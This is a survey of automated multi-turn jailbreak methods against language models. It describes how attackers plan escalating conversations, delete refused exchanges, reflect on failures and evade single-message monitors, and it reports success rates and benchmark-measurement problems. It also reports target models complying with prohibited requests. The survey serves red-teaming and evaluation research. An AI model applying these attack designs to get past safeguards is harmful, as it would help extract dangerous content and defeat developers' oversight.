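# Design components of multi-turn jailbreak attacks on language models: planning, reflection and memory

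## Multi-turn jailbreaks and how their success is measured

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model produce output that its developer has trained it to withhold, such as working malware or harassment of a named person. A multi-turn jailbreak takes place over several messages, each of which can build on the model's earlier replies. Users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Most researchers now use a second language model to write the messages, read the replies and adapt. Companies and academics run such attacks to find weaknesses before criminals do, a practice known as red teaming.

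The model under attack is the target. The attacker is the person or, in most of this research, the language model that writes to the target. A judge, which may be another language model or a simple rule, scores whether the target's output fulfils the prohibited request. Methods differ mainly in how they build the attacker, which may plan a conversation in advance, diagnose its failures, keep notes, or carry lessons from one attack to the next. Readers can seldom tell from a headline success rate how much each part contributes, because the rate also depends on the judge and on how many tries the attacker gets.

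### What makes a model refuse

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Developers then train it further on judgements, by people or other models, of which answers are better. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this often leaves the model with a refusal mechanism, meaning that it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

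A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, a judge that looked for useful content counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, at ordinary settings, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, and a rough reading by hand put the share at 42%. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of this is suppressed behaviour emerging and how much is incoherent text that the judge mistook for success. Either way, one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

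Developers therefore add other safeguards. In a 2026 proposal for grading jailbreaks by severity, Anthropic describes them as unusual ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and notes that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harm. Anthropic combines safety training with access controls, later monitoring and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI uses similar safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and has also worked on the model's training. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate against a commercial model may reflect filters as well as training, whereas a model without added filters that researchers run on their own machines has only its training to protect it.

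### Asking once and asking over several turns

Refusal training works best when a single message reveals the harmful purpose. An attacker can spread that purpose over several turns, so that each message looks innocent and the target's own replies make the next step seem like a natural continuation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn attacks, that this makes such attacks different in kind from repeating or rephrasing one malicious request. A monitor that inspects messages one at a time can miss the full objective, which may not appear in any single message.

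*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that starts with a general question and escalates in small steps. To isolate the effect of earlier turns, the researchers removed turns from a three-message conversation designed to make LLaMA-2 70b write a paragraph containing a swear word. The model complied with the second message 99.99% of the time when it followed the first, and about 36% of the time when it didn't. The last message succeeded 99.9% of the time in the full sequence and 17.3% of the time without the first turn. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring to what the model had already written, success fell below 1%. These figures come from one example and measure only how likely the reply was to open with a word of agreement, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works.

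Defences tuned to single messages can fail against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. The scoring model counted 54.2% of these attacks as successful. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. The gap probably overstates the effect of using multiple turns alone, because each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten retries, and the scoring model's judgements did not always match the researchers' definition of success.

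Developers now test single-turn and multi-turn behavior separately, and the results can differ. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges.

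### The interaction loop

Almost every automated attack runs the same loop. The notation here simplifies that of Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark that splits attacks into interchangeable parts. Let $x$ be the prohibited request and $H_{t-1}$ the conversation before turn $t$. Then

$$q_t = A(x, H_{t-1}, s_{<t}), \qquad r_t = T(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = J(r_t, x).$$

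The attacker $A$ writes a message $q_t$ from the request, the history and the scores so far. The target $T$ answers with $r_t$, and the judge $J$ gives that answer a score $s_t$. A control rule then picks one of four actions:

- continue, which adds the message and the answer to the history and moves to the next turn;
- retry, which sends a new version of the message at the same turn;
- restart, which returns to the first turn or another earlier one;
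- stop.

Li and colleagues add the usual condition for success, that the score must reach a set threshold within a maximum number of turns.

Most of these attacks assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send and read text but cannot see the target's parameters, internal states, safety classifiers or hidden instructions. White-box attacks also use internal signals, which in practice limits them to models that the attacker can run. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a black-box attacker can still delete a refused exchange before asking again, because the client program supplies the list of earlier messages with each request. The target then answers as if the refusal had never happened, while the attacker can keep a record of it.

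The judge in the loop is part of the experimental setup. A deployed system may have its own monitor, but that monitor is not given $x$ in advance and has to rely on what is observable at the time.

### An example with a harmless secret

Suppose the host of a surprise party sets up a chat assistant to answer guests' questions about the evening and tells it not to name the film she will show. One guest asks for the title, and the assistant declines.

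Before writing again, he prepares a longer conversation. He decides to ask first about the timetable, then about the food and decorations, and only then to ask questions that narrow down the film. Deciding what to do several turns ahead is called planning. The assistant tells him that the screening starts at eight and ends before ten, and that the host has ordered green cupcakes. When he asks who directed the film, it declines again.

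If he only rewords the question about the director, he is using refinement, which changes the current message but not the plan. If he deletes the refused exchange from the history and tries again from the cupcakes, he is backtracking. Reflection requires him to state why the attempt failed. He notes that the assistant answers questions about the party but treats questions about the film's makers as questions about its title, and he uses that diagnosis in later turns.

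His notes on the running time and the cupcakes are within-conversation memory. After a backtrack, they can include an exchange that no longer exists on the assistant's side. If he starts the conversation at the next party with the lesson that timetables reveal running times, that is persistent learning, which lasts beyond a single attack. A handbook on interviewing that he read beforehand would be external knowledge, because it did not come from his own attempts.

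The judge's task is easy here because the assistant either names the right film or does not. If the guest works out the title from the clues, a judge that reads only the assistant's replies still records a failure. Requests in actual tests rarely have a one-word answer, so the judge must decide whether a long reply gives any real help.

### Two benchmarks: HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Much of this research uses requests from HarmBench, a set of 510 "behaviours" that would break laws or widely held norms. They are based on a summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Of these behaviours, 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. They cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 behaviours and must leave the other 410 for testing.

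The benchmark was a response to inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in those papers, and found that changing only the maximum length of the target's answer could shift measured success by up to 30%. Multi-turn studies often use only a subset of the benchmark's behaviours, such as the 159 text behaviours that Zhang and colleagues use.

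StrongREJECT is more concerned with what counts as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories that the major providers all prohibit, and chose prompts whose answers a person could check. Their judge decides whether the target refused ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and marks the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is. After rescaling, the score is

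$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest mark on both scales. An answer with marks of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. Studies that need a yes-or-no result set a threshold; Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success.

The StrongREJECT formula penalises empty answers because Souly and colleagues repeatedly found them in jailbreak responses. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when they tried to reproduce the result, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Some methods that get past refusal training also make the target less capable, so its answers are of little use to the attacker. To check their judge, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreak methods. The judge's ranking of the methods correlated with the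 human ranking at 0.846, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking from a rule that searched for phrases of refusal correlated at −0.394, so it tended to place the worse jailbreaks higher. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of scoring in 2026, when translation attacks scored 96.0% under such a rule and 2.7% under a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions.

### Success rates, attempts and query budgets

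The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which the judge counts the attack as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most studies divide by the number of goals rather than the number of attacks. A goal may count as met whether the attack succeeded on its only try or once in several hundred tries.

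ASR@k makes the number of tries explicit. With $n$ requests and up to $k$ attempts at each,

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\text{at least one of the } k \text{ attempts at request } i \text{ succeeds}].$$

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $\theta$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\theta)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with $\theta = 0.01$, where making 90 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 1% to about 60%, even though each attempt still has a 1% chance.

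However, requests differ in difficulty, and very different spreads can produce the same average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats $\theta$ as unknown and uses a beta-binomial distribution, which lets it vary from request to request. In the Crescendo paper, PAIR, an older attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, succeeded against GPT-4 in 40.0% of runs on average. If all 50 tasks had been equally hard, ten runs each would have succeeded at least once on about 99% of them, but PAIR did so on only 76%. Its successes clustered on the easier tasks, and further tries did little for the rest.

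In multi-turn work, an attempt usually means a whole conversation, so the number of turns matters as well as the number of attempts. *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes both numbers in its notation, so ASR₅@3 is the attack success rate when the attacker is allowed three conversations of five turns each.

The query budget is the number of messages that an attack may send to the target, including retries. Novikova and colleagues cap each run at 20 messages and count exchanges that the attacker later deletes. Otherwise, an attack could backtrack, discard most of its messages and appear to have sent few. ASR@5 allows five runs, so an attack can still send up to 100 messages per request under this cap. Zhang and colleagues limit turns, retries, messages to the target and the number of strategies an attack may sample. Neither set of limits covers the computation that the attacker and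 judge use, which can differ widely between methods with the same query budget.

### Crescendo as the baseline

Crescendo remains the standard baseline for later papers. Its automated version uses GPT-4 as the attacker, which receives a description of the approach with examples of successful attacks and then writes one question at a time in response to the target's latest answer. The attacker keeps a log of each question, a summary of the reply, and the judge's verdict as a success flag and a percentage. When a separate judge detects a refusal, the program removes the question from the target's history, marks it as refused in the attacker's log, and has the attacker rephrase it, up to ten times per run.

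Crescendo therefore has simple forms of several parts in the party example, including backtracking, a basic memory within the conversation, and some external knowledge in its examples. It has a general direction but no plan for the particular conversation. The attacker learns how well a question worked but is never prompted to state why. Each run begins with an empty log, so nothing carries over from earlier runs.

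The original results from Russinovich and colleagues are now dated. They ran each of 50 tasks ten times and reported an average success rate of 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. When they counted a task as broken if any of its ten runs succeeded, the rates were 98% and 100%. The averages correspond roughly to ASR@1 and the any-of-ten rates to ASR@10.

More recent tests of Crescendo give less uniform results. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most ten messages and three retries per turn, ruled out restarts, and required three judges to agree. Under these conditions, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5, and it was the strongest of five methods on three of the four targets. Novikova and colleagues ran it against GPT-4o on HarmBench requests, with a 2024 Mistral model as the attacker and a different judge, and measured an ASR@1 of only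 4.4%. Crescendo's measured success therefore depends on the implementation and scoring as much as on the method itself.

Multi-turn attackers could easily borrow ideas from language-model agents because the two run on much the same loop. An agent pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and choosing its next action. Park and colleagues make the similarity precise by writing the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. The state is the request plus the conversation so far, the action is the next message, and the reward comes from the judge. Techniques that help agents with long tasks could also be used in an attacker, including written self-criticism as in Reflexion, an agent design from 2023. Novikova and colleagues say they modelled their attacker's memory on agents that work from a summary of bounded size, however long the task runs.

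## Planning a conversation

Crescendo gives its attacker only a general direction, and the attacker works out each message as the conversation proceeds. Many later attackers first plan several turns or the whole conversation. Planning is a separate task from writing the next message, since an attacker could follow a good plan with clumsy questions or write excellent questions that bring it no closer to its goal.

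The notation for the interaction loop needs one more symbol. Let $p_t$ be the plan in force at turn $t$. In a simplified version of the formulation by Li and colleagues,

$$p_t = U(p_{t-1}, H_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = A(x, H_{t-1}, s_{<t}, p_t).$$

The rule $U$ updates the plan based on the conversation so far, and the attacker $A$ then writes a message to carry out the updated plan. If $U$ always returns the old plan, the plan is fixed.

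Zhang and colleagues also treat the two jobs as separate parts of an attack. Their benchmark separately records whether an attack writes its messages before or during the conversation, which is easy to confuse with whether it has a plan. Crescendo uses the same strategy for every request but writes each message in response to the target's last answer. ActorAttack devises a new strategy for each request and drafts its messages before contacting the target.

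### Kinds of plan

An attacker that fixes its plan in advance takes little compute to run and is easy to reproduce, but it cannot adapt when the target resists. Some attackers that revise their plans choose among candidates by numerical score, while others use a language model to analyze the conversation and generate written reasoning about what to do next.

An attacker can also prepare several plans for the same request. If it runs them independently, the benefit of having more plans is hard to separate from the benefit of making more attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated sampling from one fixed strategy can rival an explicit list of strategies. In a true search, the attacker uses the outcome of one conversation to choose which line to explore next. This design is still less common, and 34 of the 45 attack methods that Li and colleagues catalogue follow a single line of conversation.

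Most planners work on one level, producing a list of topics or steps that the attacker turns directly into messages. Hierarchical planners divide the work among several components. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mastermind, in which one component sets the overall course, another writes the messages, and a controller monitors the conversation and decides when to change tactics.

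### ActorAttack: a plan before the first message

ActorAttack, also known as ActorBreaker, does almost all its planning before sending the target any messages. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases the attack on sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which treats both people and things as participants in a network. The attacker model builds a small tree with the prohibited request at its root. The six branches are types of "actor" related to the request, such as those who originate an idea, spread it or regulate it. The leaves are specific people, books or movements, each of which gives the attacker a starting point.

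The model writes a chain of topics that leads from one of these starting points towards the request. It then turns the chain into messages through what Ren and colleagues call self-talk. It writes a message, predicts the target's reply, and writes the next message to fit the prediction. A party guest, for example, might start from a famous composer and rehearse questions at home that lead from film music to tonight's film, guessing the assistant's answers. Ren and colleagues reasoned that language models give similar answers because they learn from similar text, which would let a rehearsal with one model work on another.

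ActorAttack has an optional last step, which takes place during the real conversation. A judge reads each reply. If the target doesn't know how to answer, the attacker starts a new conversation, and if the target refuses, the attacker rewords the question. This step raised the average success rate on HarmBench requests across five targets from 72.7% to 81.2%, with gains of 4 points on GPT-4o and 13 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the measured success therefore came from messages written without seeing the target's replies. The gain is weak evidence about the value of revising a plan mid-conversation, because rewording keeps the same chain of topics and restarting replaces the failed attempt with a new one.

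The original team measured these rates with its own judge, allowing three conversations of up to five messages for each request. Later teams measured much lower rates, and the comparison with MUSE below is one example.

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested the components of ActorAttack against DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. When they raised the number of actors from one to five, success rose and then levelled off. When they kept three actors and removed self-talk, success fell substantially on all three targets. They conclude that chains of reasoning contribute more than variety does. However, every added actor brings another conversation, and extra attempts alone would produce a rise that levels off. The self-talk result also concerns rehearsal more than planning. Although the main text speaks of removing "reasoning chains", the set-up specifies that they removed only self-talk and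 left every other setting unchanged, so the attacker still had the chain of topics as a plan.

### MUSE: a search over possible moves

In *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker plans by choosing one of three kinds of move at each turn, without a written plan. It can widen the topic to related matters, split the request into smaller questions, or change the perspective from which it asks. A language model then writes a message that carries out the chosen move.

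The choice uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a conversation so far, and each edge is a move. The program repeats a cycle of four steps:

- it follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge of what it has explored;
- it adds a new move there;
- it plays the conversation on from that point until the attack succeeds or runs out of turns;
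- it passes the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, back to every move on the path.

To decide which moves are promising, the program scores each move $a$ available in conversation $c$ by

$$\text{UCT}(c,a) = \frac{Q(c,a)}{N(c,a)} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(c)}{N(c,a)}}.$$

Here $N(c)$ counts visits to the conversation, $N(c,a)$ counts the times the program has tried the move from there, and $Q(c,a)$ adds up the successes that followed. The first term is the move's success rate so far. The second is large for moves the program has seldom tried, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the program has visited a conversation 20 times. One move led to success in 5 of 10 tries, and another in 0 of 2. The first move scores $0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05$ and the second $0 + 1.22 = 1.22$, so the program tries the second move next.

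MUSE plans in the sense that it values each move by how later turns went. This requires many conversations with the target. After each exchange, the program also sends the target the original request to check whether it would now answer. MUSE's success rate is therefore hard to compare with that of a single planned conversation unless the number of messages sent is also reported.

Yan and colleagues report an average success rate of 37.8% for their method on HarmBench requests across five targets, compared with 20.9% for ActorAttack. The rates were closer on GPT-4o, at 24.0% and 19.5%. Ren and colleagues reported 84.5% for ActorAttack against GPT-4o, so the test set-up affects these rates at least as much as the choice of method.

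The ranking of the two methods also changes from model to model. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared them on HarmBench with one attempt of at most five turns. MUSE led on Qwen2.5-7B, 51.6% to 34.6%, but trailed on Llama-3.1-8B, 18.2% to 29.6%, and on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, 6.9% to 40.9%.

In the main ablation in *MUSE*, removing any one kind of move lowered success on HarmBench against Llama-3-8B from 35.8% to between 29.1% and 30.7%, so a wider choice of moves evidently helps. The ablation doesn't show what the search contributes, because the search ran in every condition. Testing that would require a control in which the attacker picks among the same moves at random and sends the same number of messages.

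### Organised intent or accumulated context

Carefully planned attacks also tend to produce longer conversations, so their success might come from the plan or from the length. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their accumulation hypothesis is that a long history weakens refusal whatever it contains. Their organisation hypothesis is that success depends on how the attacker arranges its purpose across the turns, even when the amount of context stays the same. They tested both hypotheses on two existing attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge, and counted a score of at least 4 out of 5 as success.

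Li and colleagues tested FITD, an attack that opens with safe, related topics and gradually makes them more sensitive. It is named after the "foot-in-the-door" technique, which relies on people being more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. The researchers compared FITD with asking directly and with persistence, in which the attacker rewords the same request up to ten times after refusals and adds no other context. They used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public collection.

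Against GPT-4o, direct requests succeeded 12% of the time, persistence 18% and FITD 71%. The other three targets showed the same pattern. Persistence added 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct rate, and FITD added at least 39.

This is good evidence that sending more messages isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that accumulated context in general doesn't explain the result, because the two long conversations differ in content as well as organisation. Persistence fills the history with one harmful request and the target's refusals, whereas FITD fills it with answers. A long, friendly conversation about something unrelated would have been a fairer test of length. FITD also adjusts its messages when the target refuses, so some of its advantage comes from refinement.

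The other experiment controlled the conversations more tightly. It used MRCJ, an attack that asks a series of auxiliary questions, each labelled with a level of malice, before the final request. Li and colleagues kept the number of turns equal and changed only the sequence of questions, which rose in malice, stayed mild throughout, or came from the full range of levels in shuffled order. Each sequence led to the same 50 final requests. The table gives success rates in per cent.

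| Target | Rising | Mild, repeated | Shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |
| Llama-3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |

Li and colleagues write that the rising sequence was the strongest on every model, but it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with the shuffled order on Mistral. On Qwen2 it led by two or three requests out of 50. It led both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3. On Gemma-2-9B it was well ahead of the mild questions, but the shuffled order came within three requests of it.

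On Vicuna-7B, the rising and mild sequences both improved success by a reported 90 points, so escalation added nothing beyond the effect of mild questions. That result fits the accumulation hypothesis. The shuffled sequence did badly on the same model, which suggests that misplaced malicious questions reduced the attack's success there, though not on Mistral. On the better-defended Llama-3, the rising sequence did far better than either the mild or the shuffled one, which supports the organisation hypothesis.

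A follow-up with the same attack varied only how quickly the conversation became malicious, and the best pacing differed between targets. Li and colleagues say only that their overall finding is consistent with organisation contributing something beyond the volume of context. The data support this claim, mainly for targets that resist.

He and colleagues took finished conversations, deleted one earlier exchange at a time, and had the target answer the attacker's last message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical, meaning that the attack failed without them, and the other 52.9% were redundant. In failed attacks, only 5.9% of the earlier turns were ones whose deletion made the attack succeed.

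The split between critical and redundant turns suggests that an attack's success depends on how the conversation is organised, not only on its length. If only length mattered, deleting any one exchange should have about the same effect, since every deletion shortens the history by one. The figure of 52.9% does not mean that an attacker could drop half its turns, because two turns that do the same job will each look redundant while the other remains, although the attack may fail if both are removed. Some turns will also have been misclassified by chance, because the target's answers vary from one sample to the next.

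### Fixed, adaptive and agent-based planners

If organisation matters, an attacker that can change its plan during the conversation should do better than one that can't. Li and colleagues tested this by building three planners on the code of X-Teaming, an attack that divides its work among several cooperating models. The fixed version follows one plan from start to finish. The adaptive version chooses from a pool of plans using a bandit algorithm, which mostly picks the option with the best scores so far and sometimes tries another. The agent-based version replaces the bandit with a language model that reasons over the full history of the conversation. All three used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker model and had seven turns and the same number of retries. Their success rates on JailbreakBench requests, in per cent, were as follows.

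| Target | Fixed | Adaptive | Agent-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 81 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 27 | 34 | 47 |

Success rose at each step on every target, though some of the gains are small for a test with 100 requests. If the runs were independent, the ten-point gain on GPT-4o from fixed to adaptive would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because all four targets show it.

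The experiment doesn't show which part of the planner caused the improvement, because each step changes several parts at once. The adaptive version adds both a pool of plans and a way of choosing among them, and a pool with random choice might have brought much of the same improvement. The agent-based version replaces the numerical rule with a language model, which bases its decision on the whole conversation instead of a score. That adds within-conversation memory and lets the attacker reflect on why a message failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they compare whole configurations and do not isolate components.

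Isolating the effect of planning would require comparing two attackers that start with the same plan and read the same history, where only one may revise the plan. A second comparison could give two attackers the same pool of plans and vary only how they choose from it. Until someone runs these comparisons, the table supports only the narrower claim that attackers with more resources for deciding what to do next succeed more often with the same number of turns.

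### Does a plan keep the attack on course?

The usual argument for planning is that an attacker without a plan loses track of its goal. In the Mastermind paper, Li, He and colleagues argue that turn-by-turn attackers such as Crescendo wander into irrelevant or harmless subtopics, and that fixed plans fail as soon as the target refuses or answers unexpectedly. Mastermind's hierarchy is meant to solve both problems. Both criticisms can be checked against other experiments.

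The first problem is what *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls intent drift, in which the conversation slides from the original request to something benign, irrelevant or incoherent. The attack can then fail even if the target never refuses. *SEMA* argues that replying to the target makes drift worse, because an early, mild deflection can steer every later message. *TROJail* (2025), which trains an attacker on whole conversations, also reports that failed attacks often drift from the original intent.

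SEMA's results suggest that an attack can do very well with a completely fixed plan. Its attacker writes all the messages before seeing any reply, and the program sends them in order. On HarmBench requests with one attempt each, SEMA succeeded 79.8% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo, which reacts to every answer, and 44.7% for X-Teaming.

SEMA's advantage may come from its training rather than its fixed plan. Feng and colleagues trained its attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from the reward each one receives. Crescendo and X-Teaming used general-purpose models without such training. Two SEMA variants trained by simpler methods averaged 24.6% and 26.8% on HarmBench across three targets, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo and 75.0% for SEMA.

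The reward itself also guards against drift. It is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(k + d),$$

where $a$ measures how well the final answer matches the original request, $k$ how risky the answer is, and $d$ how detailed, each between 0 and 1. Because $a$ multiplies everything else, a dangerous and detailed answer to the wrong question earns almost nothing: with $a = 0.1$, the reward can't exceed 0.1.

SEMA's reward includes a term, $a$, that keeps the attack directed at the original goal. When Feng and colleagues removed $a$ from a smaller version of the system, average success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When they rewarded only the absence of a refusal, the attacker learned to ask entirely harmless questions and never succeeded. All these attackers planned the whole conversation in advance.

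ActorAttack, which uses an untrained planner, illustrates the same point. Against gpt-oss-20b, 91.7% of its HarmBench conversations ended without a recognisable refusal, but two of the stricter judges counted only 3.2% and 14.1% as successes. Feng and colleagues interpret this as strong drift. In one case, a request for a tutorial on identity theft ended with a question about how a famous impostor had influenced modern security practices. Some of the gap may come from vague answers to questions that were still on target, since a rule that looks for refusal phrases doesn't separate these from answers to off-target questions. In the identity theft example, though, the last step of the plan was already off target, and a plan helps only if it leads to the original request.

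Ren and colleagues found that letting ActorAttack restart or reword added 13 points to its success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives some support to the complaint that rigid plans break at the first refusal. But SEMA's program sends the next scripted message even after a refusal, and its overall results show that this often succeeds. Its advantage shrank on gpt-oss-20b, the most secure target in those tests. On that model, SEMA and Crescendo tied at 15.1% on HarmBench requests under the strictest judge and scored 39.0% and 35.2% under another, though SEMA kept a clear lead on a different set of requests.

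Recovery from a refusal also depends on the target. He et al. trained attackers that write each message after reading the conversation so far. In five-turn conversations, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed after a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. The attackers had no fixed plan and could adapt every message, but in this set-up the refusal stayed in the history that the target read before each new answer.

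## Reflection, refinement and backtracking

An attacker can respond to the target's refusal through refinement, backtracking or reflection. Most attacks combine at least two of these, so a reported gain seldom comes from just one.

### Three operations on a failed turn

Suppose the target has just refused message $q_t$. In the notation of the interaction loop, each operation changes something different:

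- refinement replaces $q_t$ with a new message $q_t'$ that serves the same step of the plan $p_t$;
- backtracking replaces the history $H_t$ that the target reads with an earlier one, $H_j$, where $j < t$;
- reflection adds a written diagnosis $z_t$ to what the attacker reads when it writes later messages.

With reflection, the attacker's rule becomes

$$q_{t+1} = A(x, H_t, s_{\le t}, p_{t+1}, z_{\le t}).$$

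The party guest can reflect, refine or backtrack without doing the other two. Suppose the assistant has just declined to tell him who directed the film. If he asks again more politely, with the refusal still in the conversation, he is only refining. If he deletes the refused exchange and sends the same question again, he is only backtracking, which can work because the assistant's answers vary from one try to the next. If he leaves the refusal in place, works out why the question failed, and uses that to word his next planned topic as a question about the timetable, he is only reflecting. He can also reflect after a success, for instance by working out why the assistant was willing to give him the running time.

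Crescendo backtracks and refines in one step, without reflecting. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues uses one module to decide when to retry or go back and another to rewrite the message. It has no reflection module, so a written diagnosis has to be included in one of the parts that write messages.

### Origins in Reflexion, PAIR and TAP

The idea of an agent that improves by criticising itself in writing owes much to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a language-model agent tried the same task repeatedly. After each failed trial, a second model read the record and wrote a short account of the mistake, and the agent read the latest few accounts before trying again. Its weights never changed. The agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation within 12 trials, while a version that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or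 seven.

A further test used questions that came with the supporting text. Showing the agent its previous attempt with a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the attempt alone.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts separately on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them unaided and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures. It stayed at 60% with tests but no reflection, and fell to 52% with reflection but no tests, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Each of these gaps is only four problems, but the pattern suggests that the quality of a diagnosis depends on the quality of the feedback behind it, which in a jailbreak attack comes from the judge. Reflection didn't help everywhere. A weaker model scored 26% with or without it, and an agent shopping on a simulated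 website showed no improvement after four trials.

Feedback-driven rewriting reached jailbreak research in the same year. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt and revises it after each failure, using the target's answer and the judge's verdict. The attacker has access to all its earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so PAIR is a single-turn attack.

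With each new prompt, PAIR's attacker also writes an "improvement" assessment that compares it with earlier attempts. When Chao and colleagues removed the instructions for this assessment, success against the open model Vicuna fell from 93% to 87% of 100 requests. But in their main results, the full system scored only 88% with the same attacker and target, so the six-point drop may be little more than variation between runs. Removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions lowered success by 17 points.

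*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the program keeps the best prompts for the next round. PAIR corresponds to a single chain in this tree. TAP's gain came largely from trying more candidates in each round. When the attacker wrote only one variation per round, success against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the initial pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the attack sent nearly twice as many messages.

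### What feedback tells the attacker

The simplest feedback is a flag that marks whether the target model refused. FITD, the foot-in-the-door attack, sets this flag by searching the reply for stock refusal phrases. An attacker can use the flag to decide when to try again but not what to change, and a vague answer counts as progress.

A similarity measure gives the attacker a number to increase. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, start from a prepared series of questions and measure how closely each reply resembles the prohibited request in meaning. Let $S_t$ be the similarity for the current reply and $S_{t-1}$ that for the previous turn. The program also sends the current message to the target without any history, and $S'_t$ is the similarity for that reply. It then chooses its next step as follows:

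- if $S_t > S_{t-1}$ and $S_t > S'_t$, it moves on to the next turn;
- if $S_t < S_{t-1}$ and $S'_t > S_{t-1}$, it goes back one turn;
- otherwise, it rewrites the current message.

Suppose the previous reply scored 0.40 and the current one 0.30. If the same message scores 0.50 without the history, the conversation so far seems to be the problem, and the program backtracks. If it scores 0.35 without the history, the message is weak either way, and the program refines it. This rule chooses between backtracking and refinement without a written diagnosis, but it requires an extra message to the target each time. The score also measures similarity of topic rather than compliance. A refusal that repeats the question in full may resemble the request more than a useful hint does, so it would take a separate test to show whether such scores track progress.

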